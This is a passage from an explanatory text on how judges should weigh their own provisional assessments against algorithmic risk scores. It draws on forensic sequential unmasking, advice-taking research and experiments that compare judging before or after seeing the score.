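The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues developed a similar but more detailed routine for forensic science, called linear sequential unmasking. If a fingerprint examiner studies a smudged print from a crime scene alongside a suspect's clean print, she may "find" in the smudge a ridge she has just seen in the clean one. She therefore marks the features of the smudge first, without access to the suspect's print, and only then compares the two. The FBI adopted a linear order of this kind after it wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

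*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the method also restricts the changes an examiner may make to her first analysis once she has seen the reference material. She must document any changes she makes, and she also states how confident she is. A court could easily borrow the documentation and the confidence rating. A judge who writes "20%, but the file is thin" has recorded in advance that she may have good reason to change her estimate. The limit on changes is harder to copy, because a rule that kept the judge close to her first 20% would prevent the score from correcting a serious mistake.

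An expanded version of the method also covers work other than comparisons. For example, a pathologist examines the body before hearing other information about the case. Under the criteria in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, an expert should first see the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for applying the method in casework, and a court could model its own form on this worksheet.

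Those criteria don't automatically put a risk score last. The score is relevant and, because it comes from a fixed formula, fairly objective, but it is also likely to bias whoever sees it. The judge's impression of the sister is relevant but not very objective. A better reason to hold the score back is that it largely summarises facts already on file, which the judge can assess without it, just as the examiner can describe the smudge without the suspect's print.

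The evidence that irrelevant information biases examiners is stronger than the evidence that sequential unmasking prevents this bias. *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias across the justice system, describes a study in which forensic anthropologists had to determine the sex of skeletal remains. Irrelevant information, such as whether the person had worn men's or women's clothing, influenced their conclusions. That is a good reason to keep such information from them, and a laboratory can often do so permanently, whereas the double check only delays showing the judge the score.

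### How the first assessment loses its independence

A provisional assessment may look independent even though the score has already influenced it through other people. A probation officer who has run the tool may call the man "high-risk" in her report, or a prosecutor who has seen the 40% may ask for cash bail because of it. *Biased and Biasing* calls the spread of one bias from person to person a bias cascade, and warns that courts can end up counting the same evidence twice. The judge would count the score once through the officer's report and again when she saw the score herself. In April 2024, a court in Oregon rejected a second opinion for a similar reason. It excluded testimony that another firearms examiner had verified a colleague's conclusions, because the verifier had known them beforehand.

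To find leaks, a court can log when each person opens the score and search the reports for its figures and labels. High agreement between provisional assessments and scores is weak evidence of a leak, since the Dane County judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases where she had not seen its recommendation. Mistakes in the score are a better test. Suppose a clerk enters another man's missed court dates for the burglary suspect, and the tool puts his risk at 60%. A judge working from the correct file has no reason to raise her own estimate. If provisional assessments tend to rise and fall with such mistakes, the score is reaching judges before they record their assessments.

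Lack of time causes a different failure. Bennett's judge can study a full report before the hearing, but a bail judge may have only a few minutes per case. *Nudge the judge* (Marder and Pina-Sánchez, 2018) includes time pressure among the conditions that shape sentencing, and cites research by Dhami and Ayton in which bail decisions often left out relevant factors. A judge in a hurry may write "20%" on the strength of the charge alone, uninfluenced by the tool but without having assessed the man. Time stamps would show how quickly she recorded her estimate. To learn whether the haste matters, the court could ask a second judge to assess a sample of the same files without time pressure, and see whether facts such as a job or a place to stay affect the second judge's estimates more than the first's.

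Some judges will type anything that unlocks the score. One might enter "20%" for everybody. Another might enter a range as wide as "0 to 60 months", so that she rarely has to explain a disagreement with the score. Repeated figures are a warning sign, but judges also repeat figures in real sentences. Marder and Pina-Sánchez report that five sentence lengths accounted for about 40% of 6,743 prison sentences for assault in England and Wales in 2011. Entries that stay the same when the facts of the case change are a stronger sign. Placeholder entries should also predict the judge's own final decisions poorly, because she does her real thinking after the score appears.

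After a few hundred cases with a tool as simple as the Public Safety Assessment, a judge may know roughly how two missed court dates will affect the score. If she then writes down the score she expects, perhaps to avoid a disagreement that she would have to justify, her estimate will match the score, but the score will not be a check on her own judgment. The gap between her estimates and the scores would shrink over the months, but it would also shrink if she were learning something useful from the tool, such as how rarely people miss court. Unlike a judge who is learning, one who is copying will probably stop giving weight to facts that the tool ignores, such as the sister's spare room. A change to the tool's formula would also reveal copying, because her provisional assessments would soon follow the new weights even if the defendants were no different.

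The judge also still sees or hears every other number when the score is hidden. In a study that Marder and Pina-Sánchez cite, experienced judges gave very different sentences in similar cases depending on what the prosecutor had requested. Guidelines in England and Wales set a starting point for each category of an offence, which could also act as an anchor. Without the score, the prosecutor's request may be the first figure the judge hears, and it could influence her estimate more than it otherwise would.

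She can avoid that by writing her estimate before anyone speaks, but in the burglary case that would be before the sister offered the room. A court with enough time could ask her for one estimate after she reads the file and another after the hearing, both before she sees the score.

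## How people revise a judgement when advice arrives afterwards

Once the judge in the burglary case has written "20%" and the clerk has handed her a score of 40%, she can keep her own figure, adopt the tool's or settle somewhere between them. Psychologists study this kind of revision in what they call a judge-advisor system. "Judge" there means anyone who makes the decision, often a student answering quiz questions for a small bonus. The participant gives a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Researchers measure the adviser's influence by the weight of advice:

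weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first says 30%, gets advice of 60% and ends at 39%, she has moved 9 of the 30 points towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means she kept her first answer, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the advice. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matches her first answer. A court that keeps provisional assessments on file could calculate the weight for every case in which the judge's estimate and the score differ.

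### How much weight people give to advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them another student's answer to each question and let them revise their own. On his sample question, the year the Suez Canal opened, a participant who answered 1905 and then saw 1830 would have done well to split the difference, since the correct answer is 1869. Most participants moved less than halfway towards the advice, and the average weight they gave it was 0.27, which would change the 1905 answer to 1885. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, and Yaniv calculated from the correct answers that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

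The advice still reduced the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. By Yaniv's calculation, adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6%. Discounting the advice made these participants only slightly less accurate, because their advisers knew no more than they did.

Participants who knew more history gave advice less weight than the others (0.20 against 0.33), which makes sense because they had less to gain from it. In a second study, with 48 participants, the better-informed half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their first answer but only 0.17 to advice far from it, while the less-informed half gave the two about the same weight (0.44 and 0.49). The better-informed half's response to distant advice is more worrying for a double check, because a score far from the judge's estimate may be the best sign that she has overlooked something, such as a second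 missed court date, and she may dismiss it because it is so far off.

The individual weights also varied widely around the averages. In the first study, 58% were about 0.3 or lower and 22% were about 0.7 or higher, so participants often either stayed near their first answer or moved most of the way to the adviser's.

### Why the first answer sticks

According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. The participant remembers why she said 1905 but can't see why the adviser said 1830, so she trusts her own answer more. If Yaniv is right, a court could reduce discounting by printing the facts behind the score next to it, as the Dane County printout did.

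People may also discount advice because they feel committed to their first answer. Yaniv doubts that this explains his results, because his participants answered privately on a computer, didn't have to justify themselves and earned money for being accurate. But a judge who records "20%, release" in a court file may have to explain a change and admit that her first view was wrong. Judges might therefore discount a score more than Yaniv's students discounted advice. Fear of blame for overruling the tool would push them the other way, and quiz experiments can't show which pressure is stronger.

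If writing down an estimate made people stick to it, that would matter for the double check. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group wrote down an estimate for each food and then saw five other people's estimates. The other group saw six people's estimates without learning what the food was, so they had no opinion of their own to protect. The group that knew the food had a larger average error (76.2 calories against 66.0) and kept its first answer in 52.5% of cases.

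A second experiment, with 89 people, left out the written first estimate. Those who knew the food still did worse (76.0 against 66.1), so merely having an opinion seems to make people use advice unevenly. Abolishing the written provisional assessment would not solve the problem in court, because a judge who has read the file has a view of the case whether or not she records it.

### Seeing the advice first or second

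Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, compared people who saw advice before deciding with people who saw it afterwards. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, revisited that comparison in five studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of them, in which people guessed someone's age from a photograph. In the first, half of the 605 participants received another person's supposed guess before they saw the photograph. The other half guessed first, then saw the advice and could revise their guess.

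The advice was really the median, or middle value, of many people's guesses. Participants who saw it first trusted it less and tended to answer a little above or below it. Rader and colleagues call this pushing away from the advice. They also found that people who saw advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and look for further cues.

In the other experiment, some of the 1,232 participants received advice that was far too high or too low, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. Bad advice influenced people more when they saw it before making their own guess. Overall, people who guessed first were more accurate, and both orders were better than no advice. This is the most direct support in the research on advice for having judges make their own assessment first. It also suggests that putting a score on the top sheet could lead judges to give too much weight to bad scores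 and too little to good ones.

In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's third experiment, by contrast, people were more accurate when they started from the advice and learned the food's name later. Forty-six participants combined five people's calorie estimates for an unnamed food, then learned its name and could revise. Their average error was 66.2 calories, compared with 78.2 for another 46 participants who saw the name and the estimates together.

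The quality of the advice probably explains much of the conflict. A simple average of the five estimates was off by about 57 calories, whereas participants in the first calorie experiment were off by 91.2 before they saw any advice, so their own opinions had little to add. The participants judging ages received a single number, sometimes a very bad one, and could learn a good deal from the photograph. A bail judge is more like the participants judging ages, because she has one moderately accurate score and a file with facts that the tool lacks. If the tool were much better or the file contained much less information, the calorie experiment might be the better guide.

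### Advice from machines

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) cites growing evidence that people use machine advice about as much as human advice. Some medical specialists, however, have given an AI's advice much more weight than Yaniv's students gave one another's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and to do it again two weeks later with the help of an AI's estimates. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did, and their influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on them less. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI, where the average weight of advice was about 0.54.

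Rosbach and colleagues interpret these results as moderate anchoring on the AI. But a weight of about a half is too high only if the AI's accuracy justifies a lower one, and in their experiment the AI generally improved accuracy. The two-week gap also makes the weight hard to interpret. An expert who looks at an image again may correct an earlier mistake unaided, and if the AI is usually right, her correction will look like movement towards it. A judge who receives the score minutes after writing her estimate will remember the estimate and may stay closer to it.

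Many courts' tools give the judge a label such as "high risk", and a weight of advice can't be calculated for a label. To study this kind of advice, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then answered "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, they moved an average of seven percentage points towards the AI's answer. People who had been nearly certain hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, but changed them more than anyone else when it contradicted them. Telling participants how accurate the AI was did not remove this pattern.

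Under Bayes' rule, people who are nearly certain should normally change their estimates less than people who are unsure. Suppose the AI answers "over 21" three times as often for people who are over 21 as for people who aren't. After seeing that answer, someone who was 50% sure the person was over 21 should become 75% sure, while someone who was 5% sure should become only about 14% sure. A judge who writes "5%" and then sees "high risk" could change her estimate by more than the label justifies.

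These large moves are consistent with Yaniv's finding that distant advice gets less weight, because a small share of a long distance can still be a big move. In his second study, close advice was on average about 24 years from the first answer, and distant advice about 94 years. The better-informed participants gave close advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17, so they would have moved roughly 8 years towards the close advice and 16 years towards the distant advice.

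Kovach and colleagues cite research in which radiologists gave an AI's advice too little weight compared with their own first view. How much weight people give such advice may depend partly on whether it agrees with them. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a study in which mental-health professionals and students first made a diagnosis, then trusted an AI's recommendation more if it matched. It also cites evidence that advice which agrees with people's first judgement makes them more certain of it.

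### The best weight on a score

How far the judge should move depends on how accurate she and the tool are, and on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors in her risk estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 20 percentage points, the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 15, and neither consistently overestimates or underestimates the risk. Suppose also that their errors have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Some correlation is likely because both rely on the same criminal record.

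If the judge gives the tool a weight of w, her final estimate combines the two figures, and its error combines their errors in the same proportions:

final error = (1 − w) × judge's error + w × tool's error

Write J and T for the two standard deviations and ρ for the correlation. Squaring the final error and averaging over all cases gives its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

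variance = (1 − w)²J² + w²T² + 2w(1 − w)ρJT

The best weight is the one that makes this variance smallest. At that point a small change in w makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)J² + 2wT² + 2(1 − 2w)ρJT = 0

Solving for w gives:

best weight = (J² − ρJT) ÷ (J² + T² − 2ρJT)

With these figures, ρJT is 0.2 × 20 × 15 = 60. The best weight on the tool's estimate is (400 − 60) ÷ (400 + 225 − 120), or about 0.67, which reduces the typical error to 13.1 points, lower than that of either the judge or the tool alone. In the burglary case, the judge would move from 20% to about 33%. Weighting the two estimates equally would be best only if she and the tool were equally accurate.

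If the judge gives the tool's score a weight of 0.3, close to what Yaniv's students gave advice, the typical error is about 15.5 points, slightly worse than using the score alone. The main danger of the judge-first order is that the judge may avoid anchoring on the tool's score but anchor on her own estimate instead. She can avoid this without giving up much of her independence. Any weight above about 0.35 beats the tool alone, and a weight of 0.5, close to the figure for the general practitioners, gives an error of 13.6 points.

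A judge can also reach an average weight of 0.3 by ignoring the score in seven cases out of ten and adopting it in the other three. Unless she is good at picking the cases in which the tool is right, her typical error is then about 18.6 points, which is larger than if she moved a little toward the score every time.

### Why an independent estimate is worth having

The next table keeps the same errors of 20 and 15 points and changes only the correlation.

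| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the tool | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 13.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 17.6 |

The less the judge's errors resemble the tool's, the more accuracy improves when their estimates are combined. When the correlation between their errors is 0.75, her estimate adds nothing to the score. A judge who sees the score first and then skims the file will tend to repeat the tool's mistakes, which raises the correlation. But a judge whose errors are independent of the tool's still has to give the score enough weight to benefit. With no correlation and a weight of 0.3 on the score, she does slightly worse than a judge with a correlation of 0.5 who uses the best weight.

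Anchoring on the score need not make the judge less accurate. If she sees the score first but still reads the file just as carefully, anchoring only gives the tool more weight in her judgement, which could help with a tool this good.

Correlated errors also make agreement between the judge and the tool less reassuring. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*, note that sources whose errors depend on each other agree more but are usually less accurate. If the judge and the tool both say 40% because both mistakenly counted another man's missed court date, their agreement is no reason for confidence. The judge may still become more confident without changing her figure. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish a person's best guess from her uncertainty about it and examine how advice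 can make overconfidence worse.

The judge can also influence the tool's score. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who think a decision through before seeking advice are more likely to tell the adviser what they think. This cannot affect a fixed formula that uses only recorded facts, but a tool like RisCanvi depends on staff ratings. If the judge mentions her 20% estimate to an officer who has yet to rate the man's attitude or family support, the officer may rate him more favourably, and the score will then partly reflect her own view. The court can prevent this by having the officer complete and seal the score before the judge starts her assessment.

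### When discounting protects the judge

A judge does better to give the score little weight if the tool is poor. Here her typical error stays at 20 points and the correlation at 0.2, while the tool's accuracy varies.

| Tool's typical error | Best weight on the tool | Typical error at a weight of 0.3 | Typical error at a weight of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 15.5 | 13.1 |
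| 20 | 0.50 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 18.1 | 22.4 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 20.2 | 28.9 |

If a tool is off by 30 points, giving its advice a weight of 0.3 is close to ideal, but a weight of 0.67 makes the judge less accurate than she would be alone. Discounting the tool's advice may have protected people in Dane County, since Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool every time would have produced more errors than the judge made. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues more broadly for discounting advice, because people who would earn more in an experiment by taking more advice also live in a world where too much trust can be very harmful.

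Judges may not know how good their tool is, and a few memorable failures may mislead them. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A judge who remembers one defendant who absconded after the tool rated them low-risk might discount the tool for years.

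A court could replace such impressions with an estimate from its own files. Nobody can observe the error in a single risk estimate, because a man with a 20% risk of missing court either appears or doesn't. But over many cases, the court could work out which combination of judges' provisional assessments and the tool's scores best predicted who missed court. It could do this only for people whom judges released, and would need to repeat the analysis whenever the tool's formula changed.

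## Experiments on order with criminal cases

Several research teams have tried the judge-first order on lay people recruited online, using criminal cases with known answers. In this section, the judge-first group answered before seeing the algorithm's assessment, and the score-first group saw it from the start.

### Judging guilt with a system that is sometimes wrong

In their laboratory simulation of RisCanvi, Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge guilt, not the risk of reoffending. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. Each case had a right answer, because all seven witness statements pointed to the same verdict, five of them clearly. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate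 it was.

Everyone answered twice in each case. People in the score-first group saw the system's rating and either confirmed it or changed it to high, medium or low. The rating then disappeared and they gave their own judgement on the same scale. The judge-first group took the same two steps in the opposite order.

| Experiment 1 | Judge-first (74 people) | Score-first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
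| System wrong: own judgement right | 49 (66.2%) | 28 (36.8%) |
| System wrong: answer right with the rating on screen | 32 (43.2%) | 26 (34.2%) |
| System wrong: accepted its rating | 10 (13.5%) | 15 (19.7%) |
| System right: own judgement right in both cases | 26 (35.1%) | 48 (63.2%) |

People who had not seen the wrong rating did 29 percentage points better in their own judgements. The rating still influenced the score-first group even though it was no longer on screen when they gave their judgements.

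The judge-first group then saw the wrong rating too, and its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. That was still nine percentage points above the score-first group's accuracy at the same step, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). In the judge-first group, 17 more people switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so at least 17 of the 49 who had the case right gave up their answer.

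In the two cases the system rated correctly, people did better if they saw its rating first. The table shows 63.2% for the score-first group and 35.1% for the judge-first group, but these figures count only people who got both cases right. If a person's two answers were independent of each other, the figures would correspond to about 79% and 59% per case. Judging first helped in the third case, which the system rated wrongly. Across all three cases, on the same assumption, the score-first group was right about 65% of the time and the judge-first group about 62%.

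For the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues recruited 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and gave each of them nine cases, three of which had a wrong rating. They dropped the ambiguous witness statements, so the right answer was more obvious. Participants gave their own judgements of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

| Average judgement of guilt, experiment 2 | Judge-first | Score-first |
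|---|---|---|
| Witnesses suggest innocence, system wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Witnesses suggest guilt, system wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Witnesses suggest innocence, system right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Witnesses suggest guilt, system right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong ratings moved people's judgements nine or ten points towards the wrong verdict, but right ratings moved them only 2 to 3.5 points towards the right one. Neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant by itself, though they were when combined (p = 0.02). The large benefit of right ratings in the first experiment had almost disappeared, perhaps because the witness statements were now so clear that a right rating added little. Because the system was right twice as often as it was wrong, the small gains offset part of the harm from wrong ratings. Over all nine cases, the judge-first group's own judgements were only about 1.4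 points closer to the right verdict.

With the rating on screen, the two groups had nearly the same results. In the judge-first group, 21.1% of people accepted at least one wrong rating, compared with 24.2% in the score-first group. The share who got all three of those cases right was 31.3% in the judge-first group and 29.5% in the score-first group.

Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should judge first and then use the AI as a second opinion. They also conclude that a third party should settle any disagreement between the person and the AI, because the AI's errors can still lead people to abandon a sound first judgement.

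### The last answers and the "medium" option

Agudo and colleagues compared the two groups at the step when the rating was on screen, because they wanted to know whether an initial judgement would improve the usual routine of confirming or modifying a rating. They did not compare the groups' last answers, although a court acts on the judge's last answer.

In the first experiment, when the system was wrong, 43.2% of the judge-first group and 36.8% of the score-first group gave the right final answer. The difference of 6.4 points has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the result is compatible with a large benefit from judging first, no benefit or some harm. The comparison also puts the judge-first group at a disadvantage, because its members gave their final answer while looking at the wrong rating, while the score-first group gave theirs after the rating was removed. The second experiment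 can't resolve this because one group gave its final answer on a three-option scale and the other on a scale from 0 to 100.

The "medium" option makes the fall in accuracy harder to interpret, because most of the errors at this step were hedges. Of the 74 people in the judge-first group, 32 chose medium, which counted as wrong because the witnesses all pointed one way. Only 10 ended up with the system's wrong rating. In the score-first group, 35 of 76 chose medium with the rating on screen.

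Hedging can be sensible for someone who doesn't know how accurate the system is. Suppose a participant is 85% sure that a defendant is innocent and then sees a rating of "high probability of guilt". If she thinks the system is right two times out of three, her confidence in his innocence should fall to 74% by Bayes' rule, and she should probably stay with "low". If she thinks it is right nine times out of ten, her confidence should fall to 39%, and "medium" fairly describes her view. She had just seen the system agree with the witnesses twice, so she had some reason to trust it.

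A two-option scale would have forced those 32 people to choose. If half had chosen the right side, 48 of the 74 would have been right, almost as many as before they saw the rating. Such a scale would also have raised the earlier figure of 66.2%, but the size of the increase depends on how many people had answered "medium" before seeing the rating, so the true fall remains uncertain. In a real case, the harm would depend on how the court acts on a medium answer. A bail judge who moves from "low" to "medium" might add a weekly phone call to the release order, or she might set bail that the defendant can't pay.

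The buttons may also have reduced the influence of the first judgement. At the second step, the judge-first group had to confirm or modify the system's rating, so people who had given a different answer had to overrule the system to restore their own. A court form could instead ask the judge whether to keep or change her own assessment, which would make that assessment the default. Agudo and colleagues did not test this wording.

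### Predicting what released defendants did

Risk predictions differ from verdicts because there may be nothing in the file to show that the tool is wrong. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen used the records of defendants whom American courts had released before trial. They built a tool similar to those in use, with an AUC of 0.66. Each of the 1,156 people who completed the experiment read short profiles of 40 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to be rearrested or miss court.

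Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another saw the tool's score next to the profile from the start. In the Update condition, people made a prediction from the profile alone, then saw the score and predicted again. Of the other three groups, one saw the score already filled in as the answer, one received an explanation of the score, and one learned after each prediction what the defendant had done.

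To measure accuracy, Green and Chen used a version of the Brier score, which rewards people for giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court, and 0 otherwise. If the man in the burglary case comes to court and isn't rearrested, a prediction of 20% earns 0.96 and a prediction of 40% earns 0.84. If he is rearrested or misses court, the 20% prediction earns 0.36 and the 40% prediction earns 0.64.

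The Update group performed best. The same was true when Green and Chen repeated the experiment with 732 people who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Both results are based on the predictions people made after seeing the score.

But the room for improvement was small, because participants averaged 0.768 and the tool 0.803 across all conditions in the bail experiment. About 32% of the defendants in the sample were rearrested or missed court, so someone who answered "30%" every time without reading a profile would have averaged about 0.78, more than the typical participant.

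The result may also have little to do with protecting people's independence. The profiles contained the five facts that the tool used, plus race and gender, so participants had almost no useful information beyond what the tool used. Most people would then do better to move closer to the tool's predictions, and the judge-first order may have helped by leading them to do so.

Green and Chen found that, in every condition, participants could not judge their own accuracy or the tool's, and did not rely on the tool more when it performed better. Participants also responded to the tool differently for Black and white defendants.

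### How seldom people change a recorded answer

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) reports experiments that show how often people change a recorded answer after seeing a computer program's prediction. Everyone answered before seeing the prediction, so the experiments can't compare this order with showing the prediction first. In the first study, 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, read descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They then saw the program's prediction, with a note that it was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again with their earlier answer still in view.

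They changed 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%), 340 towards the program's prediction and 50 away from it. Agreement with the program rose by 5.6 points, from 71.7% to 77.3%, which happens to equal the increase in the Dane County trial.

Accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%, a gain of about 72 right answers. Because the answers were yes or no, each of the 390 changes either corrected a mistake or created one. The gain therefore implies that about 231 changes corrected mistakes and about 159 created them.

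Comparing participants' switches with random ones shows whether they chose the right moments to switch. If the program was right in 68% of these cases, it made 3,502 correct predictions, compared with the participants' 3,100. The difference of 402 must come from the 1,458 answers on which they disagreed, so the program was right in about 930 of those, or 64%. If participants had chosen their 340 switches towards the program's answer at random, about 217 would have been right. By the same reasoning, about 15 of the 50 switches away from it would have been right. Random switching would therefore have produced about 232 helpful switches, almost exactly as many as the participants made.

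Participants agreed with the program more often when it was more certain, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants could sense the quality of its advice. But participants may simply have found those cases easier too. The changes they made to their answers give little reason to think they knew when the program was right and they were wrong.

Participants whose first answer matched the program's prediction became more confident, by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with those it contradicted. Participants switched to "will not reoffend" 260 times and to "will reoffend" 130 times. The program predicted no reoffending in most cases, but those predictions also appeared more persuasive than predictions of reoffending. The evidence for this weakened once the researchers allowed for differences between cases.

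### Similar accuracy in both orders

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) compared the two orders and found almost no difference in accuracy. The study used records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom were rearrested within three years. Each of the 531 participants first practised on 14 people without the tool and learned after each one whether that person had been rearrested. For the next 25, participants received the tool's estimate but were not told the outcomes. About half saw the estimate with the profile, while the others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer. In every case, participants gave the chance of rearrest as a percentage and a separate yes-or-no prediction.

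The final yes-or-no predictions were right 57.6% of the time in the judge-first group and 57.4% in the score-first group. Answering "no" for everybody would have been right about 58% of the time, and the tool was right about 66% of the time. Participants predicted rearrest too often, in 59% of cases, and often answered "yes" even when they had put the chance of rearrest below 50%.

Before seeing the tool's estimate, the judge-first group's answers were an average of 18.8 percentage points away from it. The score-first group's answers were 16.1 points away, so seeing the estimate did draw people somewhat closer. But after the judge-first group saw the estimate and revised, its answers were only 13.3 points away. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that there was no anchoring, because anchoring should have left the score-first group closest to the tool's estimate.

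That conclusion fits the final answers, but a score seen first may still have some influence, and an explicit invitation to revise may have more. Someone who has written 20% and then sees 40% next to a request for a new answer may feel that she ought to change her answer. Participants' own reports fit this explanation. People in the judge-first group said they had revised their percentages in 59% of cases, compared with 36% in the score-first group. People who see advice first may also move their estimates away from it, as Rader and colleagues found with guesses about age. Recording an assessment first can therefore increase the tool's influence on a court's final decision.

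### Following the tool more, without knowing when

Two groups can have the same accuracy for different reasons. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the Pennsylvania experiment to separate two kinds of loss. They treat a final answer as a choice between a person's own prediction and the tool's. Reliance loss comes from choosing the tool too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from choosing it in the wrong cases.

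Suppose a judge and a tool give different yes-or-no predictions in 100 cases, so that exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 of these cases the tool has an 80% chance of being right, and in the other 40 it has a 30% chance. An ideal judge would recognise which cases were which, follow the tool in the 60 and keep her own prediction in the 40. She would be right 76 times. A judge who can't tell the cases apart has to follow the tool at random:

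| | Follows the tool in 30 cases, at random | Follows the tool in 60 cases, at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 46 | 52 |
| Best possible at that rate of following | 58 | 76 |
| Reliance loss (76 minus the best possible) | 18 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss (the best possible minus right predictions) | 12 | 24 |

By following the tool more often, the judge gets six more predictions right without learning anything about when to trust it. Her reliance loss disappears, but her discrimination loss doubles. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two predictions. That maximum is 16 cases here, because always following the tool would give 60 right predictions and the ideal judge would make 76.

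In the Pennsylvania data, they found that the judge-first group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. They also argue that this group did better relative to what was possible, because the available predictions were slightly less accurate in its cases. Judging first seems to have brought people's use of the tool closer to the right amount, but it did not help them see when the tool was right. Discrimination loss can rise just because people follow the tool at a different rate, as in the example, so the higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that their judgement got worse.

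The analysis has two weak points. It assumes that people choose one prediction or the other, but many revised percentages fell in between. It also depends on what each person would have predicted alone. The score-first group never recorded this for the 25 cases with the tool, so that group's figures rely on a substitute.

### Why the results differ

The kind of case probably matters most. Agudo and colleagues gave participants witness statements that plainly contradicted the system whenever it was wrong. Participants who read them without its rating had a good chance of reaching the right verdict, so a wrong rating could greatly reduce their accuracy. In the Pennsylvania experiment, a person with a long record might never be arrested again, and nothing in the profile would indicate this. Participants had little accuracy to lose, so changing the order could make little difference. The judge-first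 order should help more when the judge has good evidence that the tool lacks.

The answer scale also affects how strong the tool's influence appears. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the judge-first group revised its estimates substantially, giving the tool's estimate an average weight of 0.37, but changed only 10.2% of its yes-or-no answers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked only for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence rating, so their 7.6% figure would exclude someone whose estimate rose from 20% to 45%. Agudo and colleagues' scale could overstate the influence, because a person who became slightly less certain and chose "medium" counted as having made an error.

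The experiments also differed in what participants knew about the tool. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed the tool's accuracy of 68% with every prediction, which may have discouraged people from following it. Agudo and colleagues think so few answers changed there partly for this reason and partly because everyone had judged first. Their own participants had no accuracy figure and saw the system get its first two cases right. In Pennsylvania, participants learned that the tool used more information than they had and that its percentages matched actual rearrest rates, so they had good reason to move their answers towards its predictions.

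Feedback seems a less likely explanation. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told a new group the true outcome after each case, this did not change how often people followed the advice. The program's performance in the early cases also made no difference. These groups had only 20 people each, so the study could have missed a modest effect. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, people who learned the outcome after every case did no better than people who had no tool.

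Extra attention to each case may explain part of the benefit that Green and Chen found. Their Update group answered each case twice, while the group that saw the score from the start answered once. A second look could improve an estimate even if the order had no effect. Agudo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking both groups for two answers per case. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the judge-first group spent longer on the task, 14.9 minutes compared with 11.4, but its accuracy was no better.

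### What lay participants cannot show

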